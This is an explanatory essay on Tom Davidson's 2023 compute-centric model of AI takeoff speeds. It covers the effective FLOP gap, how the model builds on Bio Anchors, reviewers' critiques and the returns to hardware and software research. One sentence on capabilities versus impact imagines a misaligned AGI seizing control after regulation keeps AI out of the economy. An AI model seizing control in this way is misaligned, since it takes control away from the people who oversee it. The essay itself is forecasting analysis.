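# The 2023 compute-centric model of AI takeoff and its public playground

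## The question the model answers and the work it built on

The Full Takeoff Model is a computer simulation of how quickly artificial intelligence might go from being able to automate a fifth of the world's cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), presented it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Across thousands of runs with varied inputs, the median time was about three years.

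Davidson uses "takeoff" for this stretch of time. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, takeoff runs from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Davidson starts earlier because he thinks people disagree more about the years before human-level AI, when systems already have enormous effects.

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, the long document behind the published summary, he gives several reasons why the length of takeoff matters. If takeoff is short, people get less warning that AI is dangerous or about to change everything. Safety researchers get less time with systems that are similar enough to dangerous ones to learn from but cannot yet do irreparable harm. A developer with an early lead is also more likely to still be ahead at the end, because rivals have little time to catch up.

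### What it means to automate a fifth of cognitive work

The unit of measurement is the cognitive task, which Davidson defines broadly as any part of someone's work that could in principle be done remotely or that happens in the brain. This includes nearly all office work and much of a plumber's day, such as using the look and sound of a leak to work out what has gone wrong and what to do next.

He says AI can "readily perform" a task if organisations would profit from making the engineering and workflow changes needed to hand the task over, and could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether it is a single system or a collection of narrower ones working together.

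To "readily automate" a task, AI must also run in enough copies to replace everyone who does it. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of email. If people write a billion emails a day, AI must produce more than a billion comparable ones a day to count as able to automate email. Davidson leaves the price of running the copies out of the definition because he expects it to be low. An A100, a chip in wide use at the time, rented for about $1 an hour and performed about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. A standard estimate for the human brain is ten times that, so matching the brain's computation would cost around $10 an hour. He grants that a rush for chips could push the price back up, and that the first systems to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run.

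Tasks differ enormously in importance, so each one carries a weight, its share of everything people earned in 2020:

weight of task T = total earned by everyone while doing T ÷ total earned by everyone

A person's earnings from T are the hours spent on it times the hourly wage. An accountant on $40 an hour who spends ten hours a week checking invoices adds $400 a week to the top of the fraction. Once machines do a task cheaply, its share of spending tends to fall, so with up-to-date weights, automating a task would reduce how much it counted. Fixing the weights at 2020 prevents this. The drawback is that the measure leaves out work invented after 2020, and Davidson acknowledges that new tasks appear all the time and that AI will help create them.

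Scott Alexander's blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes AI going from 20% of human jobs to 100%. This is slightly wrong, because AI could reach 20% of tasks by taking over a fifth of everybody's work without fully replacing anyone.

World GDP was about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it paid for human labour. AI able to automate 1% of cognitive tasks could therefore add about $0.5 trillion a year, 6% about $3 trillion, and 20% about $10 trillion. (In the simulation, investors "wake up" to AI at 6%, and spending on it starts to grow faster.) These estimates assume that firms deploy AI wherever it is profitable. They could be too high, because many tasks have a physical component that software cannot take over, or too low, because cheap AI would probably produce more than the people it replaced. When Davidson wrote, commercial estimates of the AI market ran from $10 billion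 to $100 billion a year. He did not much trust them, but took them as a sign that AI could not yet automate even 1% of cognitive tasks.

He says the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. AI could pass 5% with a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, and by 50% it might already be transforming the world.

### Capabilities and impact

The model's question is about what AI could do, whether or not anyone allows it. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, the speed at which AI's abilities improve as they approach and pass those of people, from impact takeoff, the speed at which AI's effect on the world grows. A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but the two can differ in speed. Regulators and cautious firms might slow the deployment of very capable systems, so that they enter the economy over several decades.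 Or the delays in deployment might shrink as AI improves, so that its effects arrive all at once. In the extreme case, regulation keeps AI out of the economy almost entirely until a misaligned AGI, one with goals its makers did not intend, seizes control.

Davidson suspects that impact matters more, and GDP is the natural way to track it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson recast this test as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and one of 2 or less slow. In long-run figures compiled by David Roodman, the economy doubled four times between 1100 and 1913, with ratios between 2 and 3, and every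 doubling since has had a ratio below 2. A simpler measure is the number of years annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%.

He reports such figures but puts the task measure first, because GDP can be a poor guide to what AI is able to do. Building a house takes materials and equipment that thinking can't replace, so going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might raise output by much less than a factor of two. GDP also lags, so dangerous abilities could exist long before they affect it. A GDP forecast also needs all the assumptions of a capabilities forecast, plus guesses about regulation, equipment and the work of fitting AI into existing businesses. Those guesses may need to differ a lot between an army and a retail chain.

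The drawback of this choice is that nobody can confirm when AI could readily automate 20% of tasks, because that depends on reorganisations that firms have not tried. Growth of 20%, by contrast, would appear in official statistics. Davidson also worries that measures of this sort may be artefacts of a growth model, with no clear counterpart in the real world.

### The argument before 2023

People had argued about takeoff for some fifteen years before the report appeared, mostly without numbers. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very rapidly, a prospect they nicknamed "foom". The collected debate includes guest posts by Carl Shulman, whom Davidson singles out for introducing many of the core ideas behind the 2023 report.

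Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the dispute as a question of how much more thinking a system gets back when it invests its thinking in better algorithms or faster hardware. He compared this return to the multiplication factor of a nuclear pile, in which each neutron must on average produce more than one successor for the reaction to grow. With a factor below one, self-improvement dies out. A factor slightly above one gives something like ordinary economic growth, and a much higher one gives an explosion. Yudkowsky posed the size of the factor as an open problem and warned against expecting precise calculations. Davidson presents his model as a version of the same inquiry that makes quantitative predictions.

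Christiano took over the gradualist side from Hanson in 2018, as Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an effect as a real one. Weaker AI should therefore have transformed the world before AGI exists. The best objection he knew of was that evolution made humans far more powerful than chimpanzees, their close relatives. Christiano thought this was a weak analogy because evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas developers will select early AI for usefulness at every step.

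Davidson agrees that progress will probably be continuous but denies that this makes it slow. Alexander compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

Economists had also been studying how automation affects growth. In a 1998 paper, Hanson modelled an economy in which computers can do the work of skilled people, and concluded that output would double within months. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones later modelled automation as a gradual transfer of tasks from workers to machines, with growth limited by whatever remains hard to improve. Trammell and Korinek surveyed this literature in *Economic growth under transformative AI* and found models for almost every outcome, from a fall in the growth rate to infinite output in finite time. In an earlier Open Philanthropy report, Davidson had called explosive growth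 by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

The results of such models depend a good deal on how long the economy takes to go from automating few tasks to automating nearly all of them. To estimate that time, Davidson tied the share of tasks that AI can do to the size of the largest AI training run.

### Bio Anchors and two changes to it

He took the link between training runs and ability from Bio Anchors, the framework that Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, set out in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Transformative AI (TAI) would speed up economic growth about tenfold. Bio Anchors treats computing power, or compute, as the main constraint on building it.

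A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Its size is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The largest run Davidson knew of in July 2022 took about 3e24 FLOP (a 3 followed by 24 zeros). Each factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, or OOM.

Cotra's forecast has three factors. One is the training requirement: how many FLOP it would have taken to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. She estimated it from comparisons with biology, such as the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, and according to the research group Epoch AI she set aside 10% for the possibility that all her comparisons fall far short. Another factor is the pair of trends in algorithms and hardware, which she extended at steady rates. The last is how much money developers will spend on a single run. Multiplied together, the trends and the spending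 give what Davidson calls effective compute:

effective compute = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × software

"Software" means the efficiency of AI algorithms relative to those of 2020. If 2025 algorithms achieve as much with one FLOP as 2020 algorithms did with ten, a training run of 1e25 FLOP in 2025 counts as 1e26. The model predicts that AGI arrives when the largest run, counted this way, passes the training requirement.

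This accounting assumes that some quantity of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020's ideas, if experts had a few years to experiment with it, and that every later idea only lowers that quantity. Anyone who thinks scaling and refining current methods will never produce the kind of algorithm AGI needs would reject this assumption, whatever numbers the model uses.

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled that her results had been about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. The essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later concluded that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, but that most of the assumptions critics attacked have held up. Both conclusions apply to some extent to Davidson's simulation, which uses Cotra's distribution of training requirements with small adjustments. Its best-guess requirement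 for AGI is 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, one order of magnitude above her median for transformative AI, because AGI is harder to achieve.

Bio Anchors can already give a rough takeoff time with one extra assumption, about how much compute some weaker AI needs. For illustration, the *Takeoff speeds report* assumes 1e30 FLOP for the weaker AI and 1e36 for AGI, a gap of six OOMs. If spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software at 40%, then with continuous compounding the rates add up to 110% a year, or about half an OOM, and crossing the gap takes roughly 13 years.

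Davidson makes two main changes to Bio Anchors. The first replaces its steady rates of progress in chips and algorithms with rates that depend on research spending. He uses semi-endogenous growth models, in which research effort drives progress but each further improvement takes more effort than the last. He expects spending to climb once investors see what AI is worth, so progress speeds up. The second change lets AI that falls short of AGI do part of the research. Better AI then leads to better chips and algorithms sooner, which makes the next training run larger. Better AI also raises GDP, and so increases the money available for computers. With these feedbacks and a higher forecast of spending, the median date for AGI is ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors, even though the training requirements are nearly the same.

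This calculation requires a computer simulation, which Jaime Sevilla, Eduardo Infante Roldán and others at Epoch coded. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* announced the website where anyone can run it. The simulation also needs a figure that Cotra did not need, which is how much more effective compute AGI requires than AI that can perform 20% of tasks. Davidson calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap, and his best guess is 10,000.

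## How much harder full automation is than partial automation

Bio Anchors has a single compute threshold, but Davidson's simulation needs one for every share of cognitive tasks, because AI that can do a tenth or a third of the work already changes the economy. He starts with 1e36 FLOP for AGI and 1e32 FLOP for AI that can readily perform 20% of tasks. The difference between them, 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), is called the effective FLOP gap. Davidson considers any gap from about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

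Both levels are far above anything he could observe. The largest training run as of July 2022, at 3e24 FLOP, was about 30 million times too small to produce AI that could do 20% of tasks and 300 billion times too small for all of them. The *Takeoff speeds report* ranks the gap between the two levels second, after the AGI requirement, among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain.

Davidson illustrates the gap with the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of AI as a tide rising over a landscape of human abilities. In Davidson's version, each patch of land is a set of tasks. Its area represents what people earned from those tasks in 2020, and its height represents the effective compute needed to train AI that can do them. The gap is how far the water must rise between covering a fifth of the land and covering all of it. Nobody has measured these heights, so the evidence is indirect.

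### Limits from AGI and from existing systems

The systems of 2022 could not readily perform 20% of tasks, so reaching that level must take more than 3e24 FLOP. If AGI takes 1e36 FLOP, the gap between the two levels is at most about 11.5 orders of magnitude.

The *Takeoff speeds report* tightens this with guesses about how far those systems fell short. Davidson had read papers on how performance improves with scale and had played with GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that OpenAI introduced in 2019 and 2020. He judged that a training run of roughly 1e27 FLOP, about 300 times larger than the biggest of 2022, would still not be enough to automate 20% of tasks, which leaves at most 9 OOMs.

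Davidson also made a cruder estimate from revenue. AI's value to the economy seemed to double every two years, and the largest training run grew about tenfold, or one OOM, in the same time. If we generously assume that 3e24 FLOP was enough for 1% of tasks, getting to 20% takes a little over four doublings, and so a little over four OOMs. That puts the 20% level above 3e28 FLOP and the gap below 7.5 OOMs. (The published summary gives 7.5 for the 3e24 run, apparently by mistake.) The estimate assumes that each OOM keeps adding value at the old rate, but Davidson thinks the rate may rise.

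The limits depend on the AGI requirement. If AGI takes only 1e30 FLOP, that is 5.5 OOMs more than the largest training run of 2022, and Davidson's best guess for the gap falls to 2 or 3 OOMs. If AGI takes 1e38 FLOP or more, his guess rises to 5 or 6. The simulation's public code repository, Epoch's *Full Takeoff Model*, has nine standard scenarios for short, medium and long timelines, which take the requirement and the gap from one shared sheet.

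So anyone who rejects the figure of 1e36 will probably want a different gap as well. One such sceptic is an unnamed reviewer who read the report before publication. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer distrusts comparisons like Cotra's between brains and artificial networks, because artificial networks have less noise, run faster and learn by a different method. The reviewer would not be surprised if artificial networks could match the brain with 1% as many connections, which would put them within a factor of ten of the systems then in use.

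### How unevenly AI learns different tasks

A wide gap is likely if some tasks suit machines much better than others, which could be true for many reasons. Some tasks come with huge numbers of examples to learn from, and some have answers that are easier to check than to produce. Tasks also differ in how reliably they must be done, with driving requiring more reliability than drafting an email.

To put a number on this, the *Takeoff speeds report* turns to an exercise by Lukas Finnveden, who extrapolated the scores of GPT models on a range of benchmarks to larger training runs. With straight-line extrapolation, the first benchmark passes 90% about 4 OOMs before the last one. With an S-shaped curve the difference is about 5. Davidson then made several adjustments:

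- He left out text completion, which is almost exactly what the models train on, and this brought the figure to about 4.
- He took off another OOM because newer training recipes get more out of each added FLOP. He had in mind the "Chinchilla" scaling rule of 2022, under which a model's training data should grow in proportion to its size.
- He added 2 OOMs because people choose benchmarks to be suitably hard for current models. Paid work has no such filter, and much of it isn't about language.

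The result is about 5 OOMs, of which the last 2 are a guess.

Training methods also differ in how much compute they need. AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the video game StarCraft II, learned partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives rewards. It had 139 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and took about 2e23 FLOP to train. GPT-1 was nearly the same size, at 117 million parameters, but took 1e19 FLOP. If language models can automate some jobs but others need training like AlphaStar's, these 4 OOMs might add to the differences between language tasks. This is why Davidson considers a gap of 8 OOMs plausible.

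Davidson also asked how much compute it takes to get from mediocre to excellent within one domain. GPT-3 used about 100 times as many FLOP as GPT-2, and its algorithms were perhaps three times better, so the two were about 2.5 orders of magnitude apart. His rough sense was that AI able to do 20% of language work would need two more jumps of that size to do all of it, which is 5 orders of magnitude, or about 4 with better training recipes.

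The estimate from Go is smaller. An intermediate amateur and the best player in the world are about 2,800 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Doubling the training compute of DeepMind's Go program added 300 to 700 points, so closing that gap takes four to nine doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs. But no one pays intermediate amateurs to play, and starting from just below professional level halves the range to between 0.5 and 1.5 OOMs.

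### Brains and IQ

Comparisons between brains suggest smaller gaps. After a few hours looking at studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson concluded that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add about 110 points. He supposes that a person with an IQ of 45 could do less than 20% of economic tasks, and that a person with an IQ of 155, which is 110 points higher, could do nearly all of them. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model ten times larger also needs ten times as much data, so training it takes 100 times the compute, which makes the gap 2 OOMs.

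The *Takeoff speeds report* shows how easily this estimate shrinks when its assumptions change. People with larger brains do not get more years of experience to learn from, so a brain ten times larger would use only ten times the compute over a lifetime, a gap of 1 OOM. Using an IQ range of 70 to 125 instead halves the estimate, and both changes together reduce it to half an OOM.

All this stretches a correlation among living people far beyond any brain that has existed, and Davidson calls the extrapolation heroic. The larger problem is that AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from those of a person with a low IQ. Someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers mentally, but calculators have done it for decades. Alexander similarly notes in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* that AI could already write coherent, well-spelled essays, which some people cannot. If machines master some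 tasks long before others, they can reach 20% automation earlier than the comparison with people suggests, and the true gap between partial and full automation is wider. Davidson therefore raises his best guess from this evidence to 2 or 3 OOMs.

Comparisons with other species give a wide range of estimates for the gap. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and better "software" perhaps adds another factor of three. If that difference is enough to cross the gap, the gap is 1 or 2 orders of magnitude. Rat brains are about a hundred times smaller than human ones. Davidson writes that it is "not crazy" to think rats could perform 20% of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it, which would make the gap 4 to 6 orders of magnitude. He finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible.

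### Partly automated jobs and long training tasks

AI might have to be nearly good enough to do a whole job before it is much help with any part of it. Giving a presentation, for example, involves research, planning, writing, checking and delivery. An AI that can write the slides from a properly formatted plan is little help if someone must first spend an afternoon putting the plan into that format.

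The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a toy example in which there are 100 basic tasks, every job uses 90 of them, and firms cannot use AI in a job until it can do 80 of the 90. If AI masters the tasks one at a time in random order, almost no jobs become automatable for a long while, and then nearly all of them do at about the same time. The gap between 20% and 100% automation would be small.

Davidson's one-year limit on workflow changes strengthens this effect. The reviewer objected to representing such practical difficulties by a smaller gap. A deployment delay and a smaller gap both shorten the measured takeoff, but events unfold differently under each. For instance, AI's improvement of its own software can become a runaway process only if the delay between inventing an improvement and using it shrinks towards zero. Making the gap smaller does not add this delay to the model.

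Training horizon, by contrast, suggests a wider gap. The term comes from Bio Anchors and means roughly how much a model must do before anyone can tell whether a small change improved it. This takes moments for predicting the next word, but might take months for running a project. Longer horizons require far more compute per data point. A horizon of one month is about 5 OOMs longer than one of ten seconds, and a year is 7.5 OOMs longer than a second. If short horizons are enough for 20% of tasks but AGI needs long ones, the gap is more than 5 OOMs. Davidson doubts how useful the concept is and doesn't know whether the two kinds of AI would need such different horizons. He takes it more seriously if AGI's training requirement turns out to be very large.

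### Putting the estimates together

Davidson gave each kind of evidence a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests, in OOMs | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | an upper limit | 5 |
| Shortcomings of 2022 systems | a tighter upper limit | 3 |
| Differences between domains | over 3; best guess 5; 8 plausible | 4 |
| Progress within one domain | over 4; best guess 5 | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | best guess 2 to 3; 0.5 plausible | 3 |
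| Animal brain size | best guess 3; 1 plausible | 2 |
| Difficulty of partial automation | smaller than otherwise | 4 |
| Training horizon | over 5 | 2 |

He based his overall figure of 4 partly on a weighted average of an adjusted version of this table. Averaging the five rows with a central number or a lower bound gives a similar figure, about 4.2.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* raised its most serious objection to this procedure. The gap is the difference in difficulty between the easiest and the hardest paid work for a machine, and the reviewer argued that progress within one domain does not measure it. AI had already crossed the whole human range in some domains before entering it in others. The range within one domain can overstate the gap, because it includes amateurs whom nobody would pay, or greatly understate it, because it leaves out the differences between domains.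 The reviewer wanted Davidson to drop most of this evidence and rely on the comparisons between domains.

The reviewer accepted the evidence from IQ, but only as a lower bound. Tasks can be plotted on a chart by the IQ they demand of a person, on the horizontal axis, and their special difficulty for machines, on the vertical axis. Automation has to spread from the bottom left corner to the top right. The IQ comparison measures only the horizontal distance, so the full distance must be longer. If one argument gives a lower bound of 2 OOMs for the gap and another gives 4, the gap is at least 4 OOMs, and it makes no sense to average the two bounds to 3.

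In the published report, Davidson partly addresses this criticism. He uses Moravec's landscape, which the reviewer had recommended, and warns that the results from single domains and from brains are underestimates. For the differences between domains, the draft gave a single figure of about 4 OOMs, while the final table gives a lower bound of 3 and a best guess of 5. But he kept the evidence from single domains and the averaging.

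The reviewer's logic is right, and applied to Davidson's own table it implies a gap of more than 4 OOMs, or more than 5 if one believes the argument from training horizons. The gap would then be smaller only if partial automation is hard or the AGI requirement is low. But these lower bounds are rough guesses, and the highest of several rough guesses will tend to be too high. A central figure of 4 is defensible, though the evidence leans towards a larger one if AGI really needs 1e36 FLOP. The reviewer also favored a larger gap, and expected a slower takeoff than Davidson's if a model of this kind applies. However, the reviewer saw a good chance that it doesn't apply, because some new algorithmic trick might lead to AGI within the decade.

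### The schedule in the code

The simulation still needs a requirement for every other share of tasks. It derives them all from the AGI requirement, which the code calls "top", and the gap, by a method that the *Takeoff speeds report* calls "pretty hacky". The code first takes the seventh root of the gap:

unit = gap^(1/7)

It then divides top by different powers of this unit. Dividing by the seventh power gives top ÷ gap, which is the 20% level. With a gap of 10,000, the unit is about 3.7, or 0.57 orders of magnitude.

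| Share of tasks | Effective FLOP required | With top 1e36 and gap 1e4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | top | 10^36 |
| 50% | top ÷ unit^4 | 10^33.7 |
| 20% | top ÷ unit^7 | 10^32 |
| 10% | top ÷ unit^8.5 | 10^31.1 |
| 5% | top ÷ unit^9.5 | 10^30.6 |
| 0% | top ÷ unit^10.5 | 10^30 |

The 5% level, for example, is 10^(36 − 0.57 × 9.5), or about 10^30.6. Between the listed points, the code interpolates linearly on the logarithm of the requirement. The requirement for AI that can perform 6% of tasks, the point at which investors wake up, is therefore a fifth of the way from the 5% level to the 10% level on that scale, at about 10^30.7.

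On this schedule, a training run below 1e30 FLOP automates nothing. The next tenfold increase in FLOP automates about 9% of tasks, and the one after that about 11%. Each of the last two automates about 22%. Davidson wanted this acceleration because each recent tenfold increase seemed to have unlocked very few tasks, and he expected a gradual shift from few to many.

In the model, the distance from 0% to 20% is always half the distance from 20% to 100%. Davidson's actual guess was that the stretch from about 1% to 20% is at least as large as the stretch from 20% to 100%, but using that guess would have made the model contradict what people could already see. Suppose AGI takes 1e30 FLOP and the gap from 20% to 100% is 4 OOMs, so that the 20% level is 1e26. If the 1% level were another 4 OOMs lower, AI could perform 1% of tasks after a training run of 1e22 FLOP. Developers had passed that level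 long before, yet AI's revenues were still far too small for AI that could perform 1% of tasks.

Halving the lower stretch reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the same example, the code sets the 0% level at 1e24 FLOP, so the 3e24 FLOP run that already existed in 2022 should have been enough for about 4% of tasks. Davidson treats the constraint as a reason to expect a gap smaller than the largest the model allows.

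Another simplification in the schedule is that the size of the largest training run alone determines which tasks AI can perform, apart from an option that lets plentiful computing power for running AI make up for a smaller training run. In a real firm, automating one task often standardises the work around it and makes neighbouring tasks easier to automate. Davidson suggests that a better model would lower the training requirement for performing 30% of tasks once AI had been able to do 20% for a few years. This would make very slow takeoffs less likely, because the remaining tasks would get easier in the meantime. It would also make very fast takeoffs less likely, because AI would have to take on the hardest tasks before the work around them had been automated. He left this effect out because his uncertainty about the requirements was already large.

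### When harder tasks make easier ones easier

Because every level depends on the same two numbers, the schedule can produce odd results. One critic found the cause in the model's code and also doubted, more broadly, that the model's structure resembles the real world.

Suppose you decide that AGI needs large amounts of reinforcement learning, and you raise its requirement from 1e36 to 1e39. You still expect language models to be enough for 20% of tasks, so to keep that level at 1e32 you must widen the gap from 1e4 to 1e7. The unit is now exactly 10, which puts the 5% level at 10^(39 − 9.5), or 10^29.5, down from 10^30.6. You changed your mind only about the hardest tasks, but AI can now do the easiest ones with less than a tenth of the compute. Investors therefore start raising their spending about 2.4 years earlier, so AI also reaches 20% of tasks sooner.

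The reason is visible if one rewrites the 5% level in terms of the 20% level:

5% level = 20% level ÷ gap^(2.5/7)

With the 20% level fixed, any increase in the gap lowers the 5% level. If the gap grows enough, the 5% level can fall even when the 20% level rises. The critic started from the inputs of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, who put AGI at 3e29 FLOP and the gap at 100. Raising AGI to 1e33 FLOP and the gap to 100,000 makes both AGI and the 20% level harder to reach, but investors still wake up sooner.

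Suppose, in the opposite case, that AI that can do 20% of tasks still needs 1e32 FLOP, but clever prompting is then enough to get it to do the rest. The gap is about 1, so AI can do no tasks below 1e32 FLOP and all of them at about that level. Compared with the best guess, investors start ramping up spending three years later, and AGI arrives only a little over a year earlier.

The critic proposed a schedule in which the lower levels depend only on the 20% level. AI that can do 10% of tasks takes about a seventh of that compute, 5% takes about a twenty-seventh, and 0% takes a hundredth. These fractions reproduce Davidson's best guess exactly, but they stay put when the gap changes. The 50% level is a weighted average:

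50% level = 0.00508 × top + 0.99492 × 20% level

With this schedule, making AGI harder doesn't change when investors start increasing AI spending faster. Takeoff with the 1e39 requirement lasts 11 years, compared with about 8.6 in the original code. In the clever-trick scenario, AGI arrives 3.4 years earlier than in the best-guess scenario.

In comments on the criticism, Davidson argued that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, then other things being equal they should also be more bunched together below it. In the critic's schedule, the size of the gap has no effect on how the easier tasks are bunched. The critic acknowledged this drawback but replied that the gap is a separate input because tasks may be bunched differently in different parts of the range. The critic wanted to point out an assumption that users of the model might not notice, and did not insist on the replacement schedule.

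Whether Davidson or the critic is right depends on why the gap is wide. If AI's abilities are just very uneven, they should be uneven across easy tasks as well as hard ones, and Davidson's rule is reasonable. If the cause affects only the hardest tasks, as in the reinforcement learning example, the rule gets the early years wrong. But if only the hardest tasks need a new kind of training that takes a lot of compute, most of the increase in the AGI requirement should come near the top. When the requirement rises from 1e36 to 1e39, the critic's schedule instead puts all three extra OOMs between 20% and 50% of tasks and leaves the distance from 50% to 100% at 2.3 OOMs.

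Davidson suspected that the exact shape of the curve matters less than the size of the gap, but the critic's examples show that the shape can move important dates by two or three years. Observations of what weak AI can do are a better guide to the lower part of the curve than either formula. *Takeoff speeds update*, a later revision of the model's inputs, used estimates of the small share of research and development tasks that existing systems could automate. It also raised the growth in effective compute from a factor of about 2.5 a year to about 12. With both changes, the model predicted full automation of the economy around 2030.

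## How spending becomes more compute, better chips and better algorithms

To cross Davidson's gap, AI developers must multiply effective compute by 10,000, and the length of takeoff depends on how quickly they manage it. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent on the run)

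Davidson states all his rates with continuous compounding, so growth of 110% multiplies a quantity by e^1.1, or about 3, in a year. Dividing a rate by 2.3 converts it to orders of magnitude a year.

In Bio Anchors, spending, chip efficiency and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about 28% a year, for a total of 84%, or 0.36 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that crossing 4 OOMs at this rate would take 11 years. It would take 15 years if spending had already reached 1% of US GDP, because Cotra assumed that spending growth would then slow to 3% a year. Davidson expected spending to grow much faster once AI looked valuable, so he had to estimate how much progress the extra money would buy.

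### What research spending buys

The simulation ties progress to cumulative research, which means everything spent so far and not only this year's budget:

level of technology = constant × (cumulative research spending)^r

Each time cumulative spending doubles, the technology doubles r times. If r is 5 and cumulative spending grows at 10% a year, the technology improves at 50% a year. Progress still gets harder, because each doubling of the technology takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.

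Epoch AI uses the same kind of relation in a later model, in a form more familiar to economists. Without an adjustment for benefits that spill over to others, it amounts to:

g(S) = θ × I^λ × S^(−φ)

Here S is the level of software, I is annual research investment and θ is a constant. A larger φ means research gets harder more quickly. If λ is 1, φ is 1/r. If λ is below 1, it acts as a parallelisation penalty, and doubling the research done in a year less than doubles that year's progress.

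To find r for hardware, Davidson divided the growth of FLOP per dollar by the growth of cumulative spending on semiconductor research, after inflation. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives four results:

| Period | r | Yearly growth of FLOP per dollar | Yearly growth of cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008 to 2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 1970 to 2018 (whole period) | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
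| 2006 to 2022 (GPUs only) | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Davidson set r to 5.2, the figure for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that trains most AI. At that value, each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes about 14% more research than the last. The simulation also lowers r towards zero as chips approach physical limits. Davidson did not study how much longer current chip technology can keep improving. He says that studying this might lower his forecast, but that a new kind of hardware could improve faster than the old one.

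Davidson also had to decide what to count as hardware research. He used the whole semiconductor industry's budget, about $80 billion in 2022. Research specifically on AI chips was perhaps a few billion dollars and had more room to grow, while computing and electronics as a whole spent about $400 billion. He thinks the narrow category matters more at first, when firms can adapt existing manufacturing to AI, and the broad one matters more later, when progress requires new ways of computing. His middle choice might therefore make modelled hardware progress too slow early on and too fast later.

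The evidence for software is much weaker. Davidson took research inputs from a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who counted the people publishing machine-learning papers and weighted them by scientists' salaries in their countries. Between 2012 and 2020, these inputs grew by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs. Davidson measured output using OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months, a growth rate of 52%. Dividing 52% by the 20% for computer vision gives an r of about 2.5. Davidson then halved it to 1.25, which means each doubling of software takes 74% more research than the last.

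### Should the returns to software be 1.25 or 2.5?

Davidson halved the figure to stay consistent with Bio Anchors. Cotra had argued that researchers working on ImageNet, the image collection behind the AlexNet comparison, can quickly see whether an idea works, and she expected them to be less efficient at reducing the compute needed for something nobody has built yet. The *Takeoff speeds report* adds that people may tend to measure progress in the fields where it is fastest. But it also argues against halving because some new algorithms save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If so, the compute needed for AGI might be falling faster than the compute needed to recognise images.

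Setting r to 2.5 brings AGI forward by about three years and shortens takeoff. In the runs with varied inputs, Davidson let r range from 0.8 to 5.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster whose shorter timelines came up in the previous section, prefers 2.5 because it fits the measurements better. He is right that the data give no reason to divide by two, but they don't establish 2.5 either. Dividing the same 52% by the 42% growth in graph research would give about 1.25 with no further adjustment. However, that would combine progress in one field with growth in researchers in another, and Davidson suspected that all of Besiroglu's growth rates were too high, which would make the true r larger. Users of the model have to decide how far to trust image recognition as a guide to AGI, and Kokotajlo and Davidson differ on that.

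Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* later put r at 1.2, close to Davidson's estimate, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This isn't quite the same quantity, because it adjusts for limited compute and for AI becoming smarter over time. The agreement is therefore weaker support for Davidson's estimate than it seems, and the range still includes 2.5.

The reviewer who had questioned the evidence for the gap also objected to how the model defines software. In the simulation, an improvement in algorithms multiplies effective compute by the same factor in a small run as in a large one. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues that better designs gain more as runs get larger. The main evidence comes from a 2021 paper by Droppo and Elibol, which compared LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers, the type behind modern language models.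 The two perform equally well at about 3.5e18 FLOP. Above that, the amount of compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer follows this rule:

C(LSTM) ÷ C0 = (C(transformer) ÷ C0)^1.18

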